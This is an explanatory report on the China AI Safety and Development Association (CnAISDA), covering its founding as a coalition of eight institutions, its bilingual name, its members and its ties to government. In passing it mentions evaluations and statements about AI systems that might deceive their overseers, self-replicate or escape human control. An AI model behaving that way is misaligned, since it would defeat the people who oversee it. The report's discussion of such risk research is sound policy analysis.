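# How CnAISDA is organized: China's AI safety institute counterpart as a network of institutions

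## What CnAISDA is and why it was built as a network

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a coalition of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and state think tanks. Its members launched it in Paris on 11 February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit, an intergovernmental meeting. They presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up since late 2023. Unlike the British and American institutes, which began as new government organisations, CnAISDA is made up of existing institutions that keep their own staff, budgets and superiors. They share a name and the job of representing China in dealings with the foreign institutes.

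CnAISDA's founders describe its purpose as "representing the Chinese side in dialogues and collaboration" with institutes around the world. This wording comes from *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), a report on the launch by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which helped organise the event. The report also states that the members acted with the support of the Chinese government. Seventeen months later, the description had hardly changed. In *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), I-AIIG listed the same eight bodies and called CnAISDA "a collaborative network" and a platform for dialogue, but also mentioned advancing research on how to evaluate frontier models, meaning the most capable ones.

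### AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that aims to reduce risks from AI, usually by testing models, doing research and working with foreign counterparts. The term is used loosely. *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* (Elmgren and Guest, November 2024) pointed out that the European Union's AI Office represented the EU when the institutes met, even though it has regulatory powers and does almost no research. A country could therefore join the group with a body quite unlike the original British institute.

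That original dates from November 2023, when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing foundational safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The planned evaluations included whether a model could help someone acquire weapons and whether it could deceive its human overseers. The institute was not a regulator and had no say over which models companies released, but it had its own budget and staff. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) puts the budget at £50 million a year and the staff at more than 100.

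In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told a parliamentary committee chair that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks. The institute is still part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it says its work includes testing leading systems before their public release.

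The American institute was announced in the same week as the British one, as a new body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. Its first tasks were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and to give researchers places to test them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*. In June 2025, according to NIST, the commerce secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By late 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the White House campaign to replace the term "AI", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*. Its duties now lean towards national security and competition. They include evaluating both American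 systems and those of adversaries, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and the center has assessed several Chinese models.

Despite being renamed, both bodies have remained part of a government department and kept a mandate to test models. CnAISDA had neither when Singer and colleagues examined it in June 2025. Some of its members test models, but they did so before CnAISDA existed and they do it under their own names.

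### The bids of 2024

China attended the early AI summits without having an AI safety institute. It sent a vice minister of science and technology to Bletchley and signed the declaration there. Its representatives also attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, but did not join the statement in which other governments committed to linking their institutes in a network.

Singer and colleagues saw no sign of a Chinese institute until June 2024, when the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed laboratory, held its annual conference. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on AI risk, spoke on a panel about AI safety, and several of the Chinese panellists responded with enthusiasm for a Chinese institute. That month, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had briefed the UN Security Council on AI, announced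 a "Chinese AI Safety Network". In July, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, publicly argued for a Chinese institute that could join the growing international group.

Also in July, the Communist Party leadership held its Third Plenum, the meeting at which it set out its economic and social plans for the next five years. Its decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The drafters placed this among public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity and did not specify which AI risks they meant. An official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu Province, writing in the *People's Daily*, went further and called for research on "frontier safety technology". None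 of this committed China to creating an institute, but many observers took it as a hint that one was coming and expected it to test models domestically. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, October 2025), Singer, Elmgren and Guest wrote that what had emerged was "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

Meanwhile, more would-be institutes were appearing. One group formed in Shanghai in July, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, headed by Zeng, followed in September. The Beijing institute shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI", and the British institute visited it in October. Websites also appeared that purported to belong to a Chinese AISI. Elmgren and Guest described the two cities' bodies as "not-so-subtly vying for a promotion to the national level", and thought there might be similar manoeuvring inside the party and the state over location,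 personnel and goals.

In September 2024, Zeng gave a speech at the United Nations with a slide that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the Chinese name CnAISDA now uses, and presented it as roughly analogous to an AISI. A website under the same Chinese name also existed by that month, with no people or organisations attached to it, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). So the name and the idea of a network were in circulation at least four months before the launch. It is not publicly known whether Zeng was describing a plan the government already backed or proposing one of his own. In late October and early November, AI policy experts in Beijing were saying that China had not yet announced its counterpart.

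Later that November the institutes held their first joint meeting, in San Francisco. The network had ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions. Kenya and Australia were invited despite having no institute, so China's lack of one cannot be the whole reason. Elmgren and Guest suggested two other causes of Chinese hesitation. Following a British and American model conflicted with China's ambition to lead, and it would be embarrassing to found an institute in order to join the network and then be refused. They also guessed at the eventual solution, writing that China might end up "stitching together a consortium" from the bodies already doing such work. CnAISDA appeared less than three months later, and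 its list of members included neither the Beijing institute nor the Shanghai group.

### Canada, France and India

By the Paris summit, ten jurisdictions had launched institutes, and a coalition was no longer unusual. Singer and colleagues group CnAISDA with three others that distribute the work among existing organisations. All three were recent, and this section describes their designs at launch.

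Canada opened its institute in November 2024. The office is in the federal industry department, while much of the research runs through the National Research Council and CIFAR, which funds university scientists. France followed in January 2025 with INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it with the economy ministry, and four existing bodies do the work, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. India announced a "hub and spoke" design the same month. The hub belongs to the government's IndiaAI Mission, and the spokes are universities and research institutes.

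In all three countries, then, the work is spread out, but a government office is openly at the center. In China, no ministry has publicly taken charge of CnAISDA, and its published address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues thought the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, might be behind it. By October, they reported that an NDRC official had publicly confirmed the government's backing, but they still called the relationship ambiguous.

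China probably didn't take the idea from France or India either, since Zeng showed his slide about four months before either country announced its design. The subject matter differs too. At launch, neither France nor India mentioned AI systems that might escape human control, whereas the document CnAISDA's founders handed out in Paris calls for early warning thresholds for systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks".

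### Two explanations

Singer and colleagues argued in an October 2025 article that China chose a coalition out of "political pragmatism", because the government did not have to "pick winners" among institutions with competing claims and the party could decide later who should do what.

This explanation fits the circumstances, since there were real competitors and no obvious choice among them. In October 2024, IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by Elmgren and Guest, recommended five bodies for different purposes: a think tank under the industry ministry for evaluations, a committee of the national standards body for standards, the Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research, and BAAI and I-AIIG for international cooperation. Most of CnAISDA's eventual members appear in that survey. Promoting any one of them would have meant passing over others with a stronger claim to part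 of the job. Still, the explanation is an inference. Those who proposed it interviewed dozens of people but quote no official or founder giving this reason, and the accounts of rivalry that support it are largely their own.

Shortly afterwards, the newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author attended several of the Paris side events, gave a less flattering explanation. It described the coalition as a sign that Chinese research institutions lacked unified leadership on AI safety and that the government had "not yet fully decided on its approach", or perhaps preferred to leave things as they were. The author called CnAISDA "a loose network" and doubted that it would matter much without an agenda, authority and resources.

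Comparing CnAISDA with its counterparts in Canada, France and India helps separate the two explanations. France avoided choosing among its expert bodies but still put a government office in charge of them, so a wish not to pick winners can explain why CnAISDA has eight members but not why it has no visible centre. Indecision explains the missing centre better, as does a lack of resources. In October 2025 CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own. The competition also continued after Paris. Zeng, whose institute CnAISDA had left out, inaugurated an international research network on AI development and governance in late 2025, according to the joint statement of AIR Net (2025).

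Some evidence suggests that the network is a deliberate design rather than a stopgap. A ministry has publicly vouched for CnAISDA, so it has at least decided that CnAISDA may speak for China. A stopgap should also change once the government decides what it wants, but in July 2026 CnAISDA had the same eight members and much the same stated purpose as at its launch. But that stability is equally consistent with the second half of the Geopolitechs reading, that the government is content with the status quo.

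The two accounts are compatible and may describe the same situation, since a government that has not decided who should supervise AI safety has good reason not to choose one institution. They differ on whether the coalition was the intended result or a way to postpone the decision. Testimony from the NDRC or the founders could settle this, especially if it showed whether anyone formally proposed a single national institute and who rejected the idea. Without such testimony, the coalition will look like a placeholder if the government gives one body, old or new, the power to test models, and more like the intended result if it gives CnAISDA a budget and a department to report to.

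Neither had happened publicly by autumn 2026, and the wider question of supervision was still open. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for quickly establishing a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. The party leadership had set a similar goal at the Third Plenum more than two years earlier.

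## The Chinese name, its translations and the order of "development" and "safety"

CnAISDA's full Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally "China Artificial Intelligence Development and Safety Research Network". Chinese puts the main noun of such a phrase last, so the final word, 网络 ("network"), identifies the kind of body, and the words before it narrow that down.

| Chinese | Pronunciation | Meaning | In the usual English name |
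|---|---|---|---|
| 中国 | Zhongguo | China | China |
| 人工智能 | rengong zhineng | artificial intelligence | AI |
| 发展 | fazhan | development | Development, but in second place |
| 与 | yu | and | and |
| 安全 | anquan | safety or security | Safety, but in first place |
| 研究 | yanjiu | research | absent |
| 网络 | wangluo | network | Association |

The usual English name, China AI Safety and Development Association, therefore reverses the two aims, leaves out "research" and replaces "network" with "association". Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) shortens the Chinese name to its last two words, 研究网络 ("research network"), neither of which is in the English name. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank under the industry ministry and one of the network's eight members, wrote the text as an account of the July 2025 World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai,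 and Secrss reposted it.

### The English variants

CnAISDA's website went online at cnaisi.cn a few days before the Paris launch. It was only in English, and Singer and colleagues still found no Chinese version in June 2025. The "aisi" in the address apparently stands for "AI safety institute", although the founders left "institute" out of the organization's name.

The English name varied from the start. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now heads a security studies centre at Tsinghua, presented the new body to foreign audiences on a panel in Paris as the AI Development and Safety Network, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*. Her opinion piece for the South China Morning Post a few days later, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), called it the "AI Safety and Development Network".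 The Institute for AI International Governance used both orders in a single report on the launch, with "development" first in the headline and "safety" first in the closing paragraph.

| Date | English form | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 (first archived) | China AI Development and Safety Network | An earlier website with the same Chinese name and no named owner, according to DigiChina |
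| September 2024 | China AI Development and Safety Research Network | Zeng Yi, on a slide at the United Nations, according to Singer and colleagues |
| By 6 February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association | CnAISDA, according to DigiChina |
| February 2025 | AI Development and Safety Network | Fu Ying, on a panel in Paris, according to the BBC |
| 12 February 2025 | AI Safety and Development Network | Fu, in the South China Morning Post |
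| 12 February 2025 | China AI Development and Safety Association, and the same with "Safety" first | Institute for AI International Governance |
| 9 March 2026 | China AI Development & Safety Association | I-AIIG, in a report on a foreign visit |
| 22 July 2026 | China AI Safety and Development Association | Institute for AI International Governance |

The July 2026 entry is the latest dated use found by early December 2026, so "Safety and Development Association" is the current form, though it does not seem to be strictly enforced. In March 2026, when the Safe AI Forum, a foreign non-profit, visited Tsinghua, I-AIIG (2026) put "development" first again and added the abbreviation CnAISDA, although that order would give CnAIDSA. An undated analysis, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, uses the same abbreviation for a "Network",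 so the final A stands for nothing.

### Safety, security and 安全

English speakers usually distinguish safety (from accidents and unintended harm) from security (from attacks and other deliberate threats). Chinese has one everyday word for both, 安全. DigiChina gives "national security" (国家安全) and "cybersecurity" (网络安全) as examples of its other uses. CnAISDA's name also contains both 网络 and 安全, but there 网络 means a group of organisations, not computer networks as in "cybersecurity".

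The AI safety commitments that CnAISDA's members launched at WAIC in July 2025 show how translators handle 安全. The word appears once in the Chinese title and is translated as "Security and Safety" in the English one. In the body, the translation depends on the subject. It is "security" in the passages on training data and infrastructure, and "safety" where the text pairs it with the reliability of models. The translators used both words for the teams that companies are to set up, and both in the opposite order for research on frontier risks. In CnAISDA's name, they translated 安全 only as "Safety".

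State media have translated the same Chinese words in two ways within one sentence. According to CGTN's *Live* (2025), a notice from China's international broadcaster, the "Safety and Development" Association was hosting a forum on "AI Development and Security". The forum's theme in Chinese was 人工智能发展与安全, which is also the middle part of the host's Chinese name.

The difference matters because 安全 has been used for longer and more broadly in Chinese AI policy than "AI safety" has in English. CAICT published a framework for AI 安全 in 2018, before today's AI safety community had taken shape, according to DigiChina. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to carry out 安全 assessments, which Singer and colleagues describe as mainly a means of preventing politically sensitive output. CnAISDA's launch document emphasized dangerous or uncontrollable models, as its English name might suggest,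 but the Chinese word would equally cover data protection, hacking and censorship.

### The official formula

Chinese officials were pairing 发展 with 安全 before CnAISDA existed. Article 3 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's generative AI rules, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), commits the state to 发展和安全并重, "giving equal weight to development and security". Six other agencies agreed to the rules, including the NDRC, which later vouched for CnAISDA, and the industry ministry, which oversees two of CnAISDA's members.

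The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023, contains the same phrase. China (2025) submitted the Chinese text to a United Nations commission two years later. At CnAISDA's launch in Paris, Xue Lan, who heads I-AIIG, introduced the new body as a way of implementing the initiative. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, on the government's Belt and Road Portal, translates the phrase as "attaching equal importance to development and security". The headline uses "safety" and the text uses "security", and an English reader can't tell from the article that both translate the same Chinese word.

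Xi used the formula again in his keynote at WAIC on 17 July 2026. In *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, Xi (2026) said that China had always given equal weight to development and 安全, and was improving its laws, policies and ethical guidelines so that AI, like a fine horse, could run both fast and steadily. The conference chair's statement uses a variant, 统筹发展和安全, "coordinating development and security". This version is weaker because it requires officials to plan for the two together without specifying how much each should count. The distinction tends to disappear in English. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that Xi promised to "balance" development and security, although the speech used the "equal weight" version.

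"Development" comes first in all of these texts, as it does in CnAISDA's Chinese name.

### What the word order can show

The formula asserts that development and safety have equal weight, although the simplest interpretation of the word order is that development ranks first. That interpretation partly fits Chinese policy. Singer and colleagues judged in June 2025 that the leadership's immediate priority was innovation for economic growth. The formula's effect, however, has depended on where officials put it. In 2023 they added it to the final version of the generative AI rules, which replaced a more restrictive draft, so "equal weight" was a gain for development. In the 2026 speech, Xi used it after a passage on the growth of the AI industry to introduce a list of safeguards.

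Another stock phrase reverses the order. In the July 2025 commitments, CnAISDA's members promised to use high-level 安全 to support high-quality development. Although 安全 comes first in this phrase, it is the means and development is the end, so word order in these stock phrases is a poor guide to which term has priority.

The order of the two words is also a poor guide to change. "Development" stayed first even though several specialists, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* after the 2026 speech, saw more official attention to safety. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observed that safety used to sit at the bottom of leaders' remarks and had now moved up. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted Xi's first known reference to the loss of control over AI, but doubted that China's leaders share the international safety community's worries about alignment, meaning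 whether AI systems will pursue the goals people intend.

Singer and colleagues suggest instead that CnAISDA fitted the name to each audience, putting safety first for foreigners and development first at home. The best evidence is a page from Tsinghua CISS, the centre that Fu heads, titled *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025). It includes her answer about why China had no AI safety institute, first in Chinese and then in English. The English follows the Chinese closely except in the name, where it puts "Safety" first and omits "Research".

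The order does not always depend on the audience, however. I-AIIG put "development" first in English on the day after the launch and again a year later, both times in news items about meetings with foreigners. Fu used both orders in English within days, if the BBC's paraphrase is accurate. These could be slips by people translating from the Chinese, as the mismatched abbreviation of March 2026 suggests. If so, the choice to put "safety" first in the official English name may still have been deliberate, but nobody seems to have insisted on that order.

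English-speaking analysts with no Chinese institution to promote also reverse the pair, so a reversal in translation is weak evidence of a strategy. DigiChina describes Xi's core message as a balance between "security and development", and Geopolitechs writes of "balancing AI safety and development".

A simpler explanation of the Chinese order is that 发展 and 安全 form a set phrase, and whoever named the network followed convention. DigiChina's account of the formula suggests this, though DigiChina does not discuss the order itself. The explanation fits every Chinese text above in which the two words are paired side by side. It also explains why the Chinese order has stayed the same while the English order has varied. It does not explain why the official English name departs from the convention, since government translators had already produced a version of the formula with "development" first.

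The Chinese name probably puts "development" first by convention, and the founders probably chose to put "safety" first in English. That choice doesn't necessarily mean they had different priorities at home and abroad. They wanted to deal with AI safety institutes, and both the web address and a name beginning "China AI Safety" make CnAISDA's resemblance to them obvious. This explanation is inferred from the pattern of names, as no founder has publicly explained the order.

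### "Network" or "association"

Fu explained why the name uses 网络 ("network") rather than 研究所 ("research institute"). She said in Paris that many Chinese government departments, institutions and companies already worked on AI safety, and that a network would let all of them take part and share what they knew. This is the nearest thing to a founder's account of CnAISDA's form, although Fu was not among the people named on its website. It does not settle whether the coalition was a deliberate design or a way to postpone a decision.

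Her explanation makes the choice of "association" in the English name harder to understand, since "network" would have conveyed the point. Chinese has a separate word for an association, 协会 (xiehui), which usually means a registered organisation, and the founders did not use it. Singer and colleagues conjecture that the founders may have wanted to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

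The dates are consistent with this conjecture. Both English versions from September 2024 use "Network", and "Association" appears only after the International Network's San Francisco meeting that November. The bilingual document from the Paris launch is also consistent with it. The English text uses "associations" for 安全研究网络, which the Chinese lists among the kinds of national body that countries have set up, but "networks" for the international research 网络 that the document proposes. The translators may have been reserving "network" for international groupings, or they may just have been matching a name that someone else had already chosen, in which case the document is not further evidence for the conjecture.

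Fu's own usage counts against this idea. She still used "Network" in English in February 2025, before an audience that included people connected to the institutes, and showed no concern that anyone would confuse the two. Singer and colleagues offer the idea only as a possibility and cite no one involved in the naming.

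## The members, the role of Tsinghua and the question of a secretariat

The network has eight known members. DigiChina took the list from CnAISDA's website in early February 2025, and the Institute for AI International Governance named the same eight in July 2026. Two are universities, four are laboratories or research institutes, and two are think tanks under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

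| Member | Type | Supervising body or main backer | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | Ministry of Education | AI policy research; benchmarks and automated evaluation of frontier models |
| Peking University | University | Ministry of Education | Research on alignment |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Laboratory | Beijing city government (backer) | Safety evaluations; dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists |
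| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Laboratory | Shanghai city government (backer) | Evaluation of frontier risks and a framework for managing them |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute | Shanghai city government (backer) | Computer science and AI research; co-organised the Paris launch |
| Institute of Automation | Research institute | Chinese Academy of Sciences | AI ethics and governance; brain-inspired AI |
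| CAICT | Think tank and testing body | MIIT | Safety evaluations, standards and company commitments |
| CCID | Think tank and service provider | MIIT | Industrial research; support for industry associations |

Some English texts make the list look longer than it is. In its report on the Paris launch, the Institute for AI International Governance used two other English names for CCID, both closer to its Chinese name, and named the Chinese Academy of Sciences as a whole instead of its Institute of Automation. It also ended the list with "etc.", and the 2026 version of the list begins with "including", so CnAISDA may have members that nobody has named.

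The eight members differ greatly in how much they do on AI safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory probably does the most on extreme risks. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing them. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a companion report describes tests of 18 models for warning signs in areas such as cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. AI Frontiers pointed out that the laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software.

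CAICT aims its testing more at companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for a first batch of assessments in 2026. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality and nature of the members' evaluations are sometimes unclear. Some tests check for output that the government considers harmful to China's image, and others check whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals.

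BAAI has some of the best foreign contacts. It was closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), according to IAPS, and it has worked with Singapore on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. But in March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing still allows non-commercial contact, though AI Frontiers expected it to discourage that too. This is a handicap for CnAISDA, whose main job is to deal with foreign institutes.

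### Why CCID is a member

Singer and colleagues call CCID the most surprising member. It had taken part in unofficial international talks on the digital economy but had only a small role in AI policy abroad. It mainly does research and technical work for the government and supports industry bodies. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Another part of CCID offers testing and other services to the military industry.

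They guess that CCID might coordinate and support CnAISDA, as it seems to do for industry associations, or that it might represent the "development" half of CnAISDA's name and balance the members who care most about safety.

Little has happened since to support the first guess. CnAISDA's contact details are at Tsinghua, and CAICT led the launch of the members' safety commitments in July 2025. In CAICT's account, which Secrss reposted, CCID appears only as one of the bodies that presented the commitments with CAICT.

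The second guess is harder to test. CCID's head, Zhang Li, took part in CnAISDA's session at WAIC that month, but so did the head of CAICT, which already had close ties to industry. The development side would therefore have been represented without CCID. The ministry may also simply have put forward both of its think tanks.

### Who is outside

Beijing-AISI is the most notable institution missing from CnAISDA, but its dean, Zeng Yi, was listed on CnAISDA's website in 2025. AI Frontiers gives his affiliation there as the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so he seems to have been included through the academy's Institute of Automation. He still held posts at both Beijing-AISI and the Institute of Automation that autumn, according to ANSO (2025), an international alliance of science organisations.

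His position may have changed since. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026) appears to list his affiliations as Renmin University of China and Beijing-AISI, but not the Institute of Automation. If he has left the institute, one of the experts CnAISDA listed in 2025 no longer works for a member.

The eight members also do not include the Shanghai group that formed in July 2024, or any company, regulator or government department. This seems inconsistent with Fu Ying's explanation that a network would let government departments, institutions and companies all take part. Companies have signed the commitments that the members launched, but signing did not make them members.

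### Tsinghua as the hub

CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and many of its people work there. In October 2025, AI Frontiers named six leaders besides Fu. Three are at Tsinghua: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and the computer scientist Xu Wei. The others were Zeng, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Wei Kai of CAICT. The analysts called these people "leaders", but CnAISDA's website, which listed ten people in February 2025, called them "experts" and gave them no roles.

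The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute adds to Tsinghua's influence. It bears Yao's given name, and he was its founding dean. It organised the Paris launch with I-AIIG, which Xue heads, so each organiser was closely tied to a senior Tsinghua professor. In July 2026, three of the four co-hosts of a CnAISDA workshop were Tsinghua units.

Singer and colleagues attribute this partly to the role of universities in Chinese politics. Academics often bring policy ideas to officials and advise senior leaders, and Tsinghua is pre-eminent in science and engineering. American education influenced its founding, and it has had strong foreign ties ever since. Xue is dean of its Schwarzman Scholars master's programme, where about 80 per cent of students come from outside China. Tsinghua's foreign ties make it a convenient base for a body that mostly talks to foreigners.

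None of this gives Tsinghua authority over the other members. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory answer to their own superiors or backers. CAICT led the 2025 commitments, which suggests that the member with the relevant expertise takes charge of a task.

### Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying

Yao gives CnAISDA scientific standing. He heads both the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and the College of AI at Tsinghua, and Xi Jinping has praised his work in a public letter. He is also one of the main conveners of IDAIS, where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings about extreme risks. He has given similar warnings in China. At WAIC in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that people would be eliminated if they did nothing.

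Xue, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet, is closer to policymaking. He chaired a committee advising the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, which called for keeping AI under human control at all times. He led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. He, Yao and others co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of control over autonomous systems. He also chaired CnAISDA's launch.

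Fu is the diplomat of the three, and the Tsinghua centre she heads has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. AI Frontiers describes her as CnAISDA's primary public spokesperson. Yet Singer and colleagues found no mention of her on CnAISDA's website in June 2025, and she has no announced post there. This may not mean much, since CnAISDA had not announced a director or any other officers either. But it leaves unclear whether she speaks on instructions from the members or the government, or on her own initiative.

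Fu's emphasis differs somewhat from Yao's. In her article for the South China Morning Post, she treats geopolitical interference as a separate level of AI safety concern, alongside the risks of current applications and future systems. She also defends open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, arguing that openness helps people find flaws sooner.

All three signed the "Shanghai Consensus" of July 2025, which warned that future AI systems might deceive people and escape their control. The statement came from IDAIS, so it is evidence of what CnAISDA's most prominent figures think but not of any agreement among its eight members.

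### Is there a secretariat?

A secretariat is a standing office that runs an organisation's daily business for its members. No published account of CnAISDA identifies one, and no announcement of one had been found by early December 2026.

| Date | Source | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2025 | DigiChina | No director announced; unclear whether there would be a secretariat |
| Early 2025 | Geopolitechs | No secretariat or executive body |
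| June 2025 | Singer and colleagues | A secretariat is a future possibility; no apparent dedicated staff, research teams or budget |
| October 2025 | AI Frontiers | No dedicated staff or budget |
| July 2026 | Institute for AI International Governance | Describes a "collaborative network"; mentions no secretariat, staff or budget |

These findings are not equally strong. DigiChina's Caroline Meinhardt and Graham Webster wrote before the launch and relied on a website full of broken links. Only Geopolitechs says outright that there was no secretariat, but its author does not explain how they knew. The June and October findings come from the same three analysts, who based the later article largely on the earlier paper, so the October finding is an update rather than independent confirmation. The lack of any mention of a secretariat in July 2026 is weaker evidence, because a news item about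 a workshop need not mention one.

CAICT is very unlikely to be CnAISDA's secretariat. In a single sentence of its July 2025 account, CAICT calls itself a "member" of CnAISDA and the "secretariat unit" of another body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose secretary-general is CAICT's president. If CAICT were also CnAISDA's secretariat, it would probably have said so there.

Tsinghua staff may be doing a secretariat's work without the title. I-AIIG staff, for example, wrote and reviewed the July 2026 report that sets out CnAISDA's future plans. Singer and colleagues thought Yao, Xue and Fu could form part of a secretariat if the members ever created one. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites a page on the website accessed on 1 April 2026, so somebody was still keeping the site online then.

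Some of the same people are officers of a standards group described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The group held its first meeting on 31 March 2026, apparently under the national cybersecurity standards committee. Zhou Bowen chairs it, and Wei Kai is one of four vice-chairs, alongside people from organisations including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CnAISDA has published no comparable list of officers.

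There is a wide gap between CnAISDA and the well-funded British institute. As Singer and colleagues described it in 2025, CnAISDA did not have even an office of five people.

### Legal form

It is also unclear whether CnAISDA exists as a legal entity. In China an association normally gains that status by registering with the civil affairs authorities as a "social organisation" (社会团体). Under the State Council's regulations, as amended in 2016, the founders must first find a government department or an authorised body to act as the association's supervisor. They also need:

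- at least 30 institutional members, 50 individual members, or 50 members of both kinds together;
- a fixed address and full-time staff;
- at least 100,000 yuan (roughly £10,000) in funds, for a national association.

CnAISDA, as its members and outside analysts describe it, would not meet these conditions. It has eight known institutional members, and analysts found no dedicated staff. Neither I-AIIG nor the analysts mention a registration. CnAISDA could still be registered, and the State Council can exempt organisations from registering. But it seems most likely to be an informal arrangement among its members, which would fit the founders' decision not to use the Chinese word for a registered association.

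If CnAISDA has no legal personality, one of its members would have to sign contracts, employ staff or hold money on its behalf. A foreign institute that wanted a formal agreement would need to know which of the eight members was signing and whether the signature bound the other seven.

### Government backing and government supervision

The trade news service MLex called CnAISDA "semi-governmental" in *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit*. The term fairly summarizes CnAISDA's standing but is not a legal category. DigiChina saw no clear indication that CnAISDA was a government office.

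The people who launched CnAISDA have consistently said that it has the government's support. Fu said so in Paris on 10 February 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS, and again in her newspaper article two days later. I-AIIG's report on the launch used nearly the same words. All three statements came from Tsinghua, so they amount to a single claim by people close to CnAISDA.

Huo Fupeng, who directs the NDRC's Center for Innovation-Driven Development, said at CnAISDA's WAIC session on 26 July 2025 that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI, whose staff followed the conference closely, calls this the first public confirmation by an official.

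In the words that Concordia AI quotes, Huo does not identify which part of the government gave the support. The NDRC is a reasonable guess because he is one of its officials, though he heads a centre there rather than the commission itself. But the industry ministry has a more visible connection, since two of its think tanks are members and the director of one of its AI laboratories spoke in Paris.

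Backing is also different from supervision. A government that backs CnAISDA approves of it and lets it represent China abroad, while a department that supervised it could also appoint its head, approve its plans and budget, and answer for its work. There is good evidence that the government backs CnAISDA, but no department has publicly accepted responsibility for it as a whole.

The state does not need such a department to keep control, because it already supervises every member, as DigiChina noted. The industry ministry can instruct CAICT and CCID, and the education ministry can instruct the two universities, but neither ministry can direct all eight members. A foreign official who wants to know whether a proposal has Beijing's approval can call the number at Tsinghua, but it is not publicly known whom Tsinghua would then have to ask.

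## How the members act together

CnAISDA has published no rules on how its eight members make decisions or divide the work. The best evidence of how they do this comes from three events held under its name.

| Event | Role of CnAISDA | Organisers or co-hosts | Who led the content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 11 February 2025 | Host | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and I-AIIG | Xue Lan chaired; drafters of the initiative unknown | Six-point initiative on international cooperation |
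| Shanghai, 26 July 2025 | Host | No member named | CAICT, for the safety commitments | Seven commitments for companies |
| Shanghai, 18 July 2026 | Organiser | Three Tsinghua units and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies | Speakers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory | No joint document reported |

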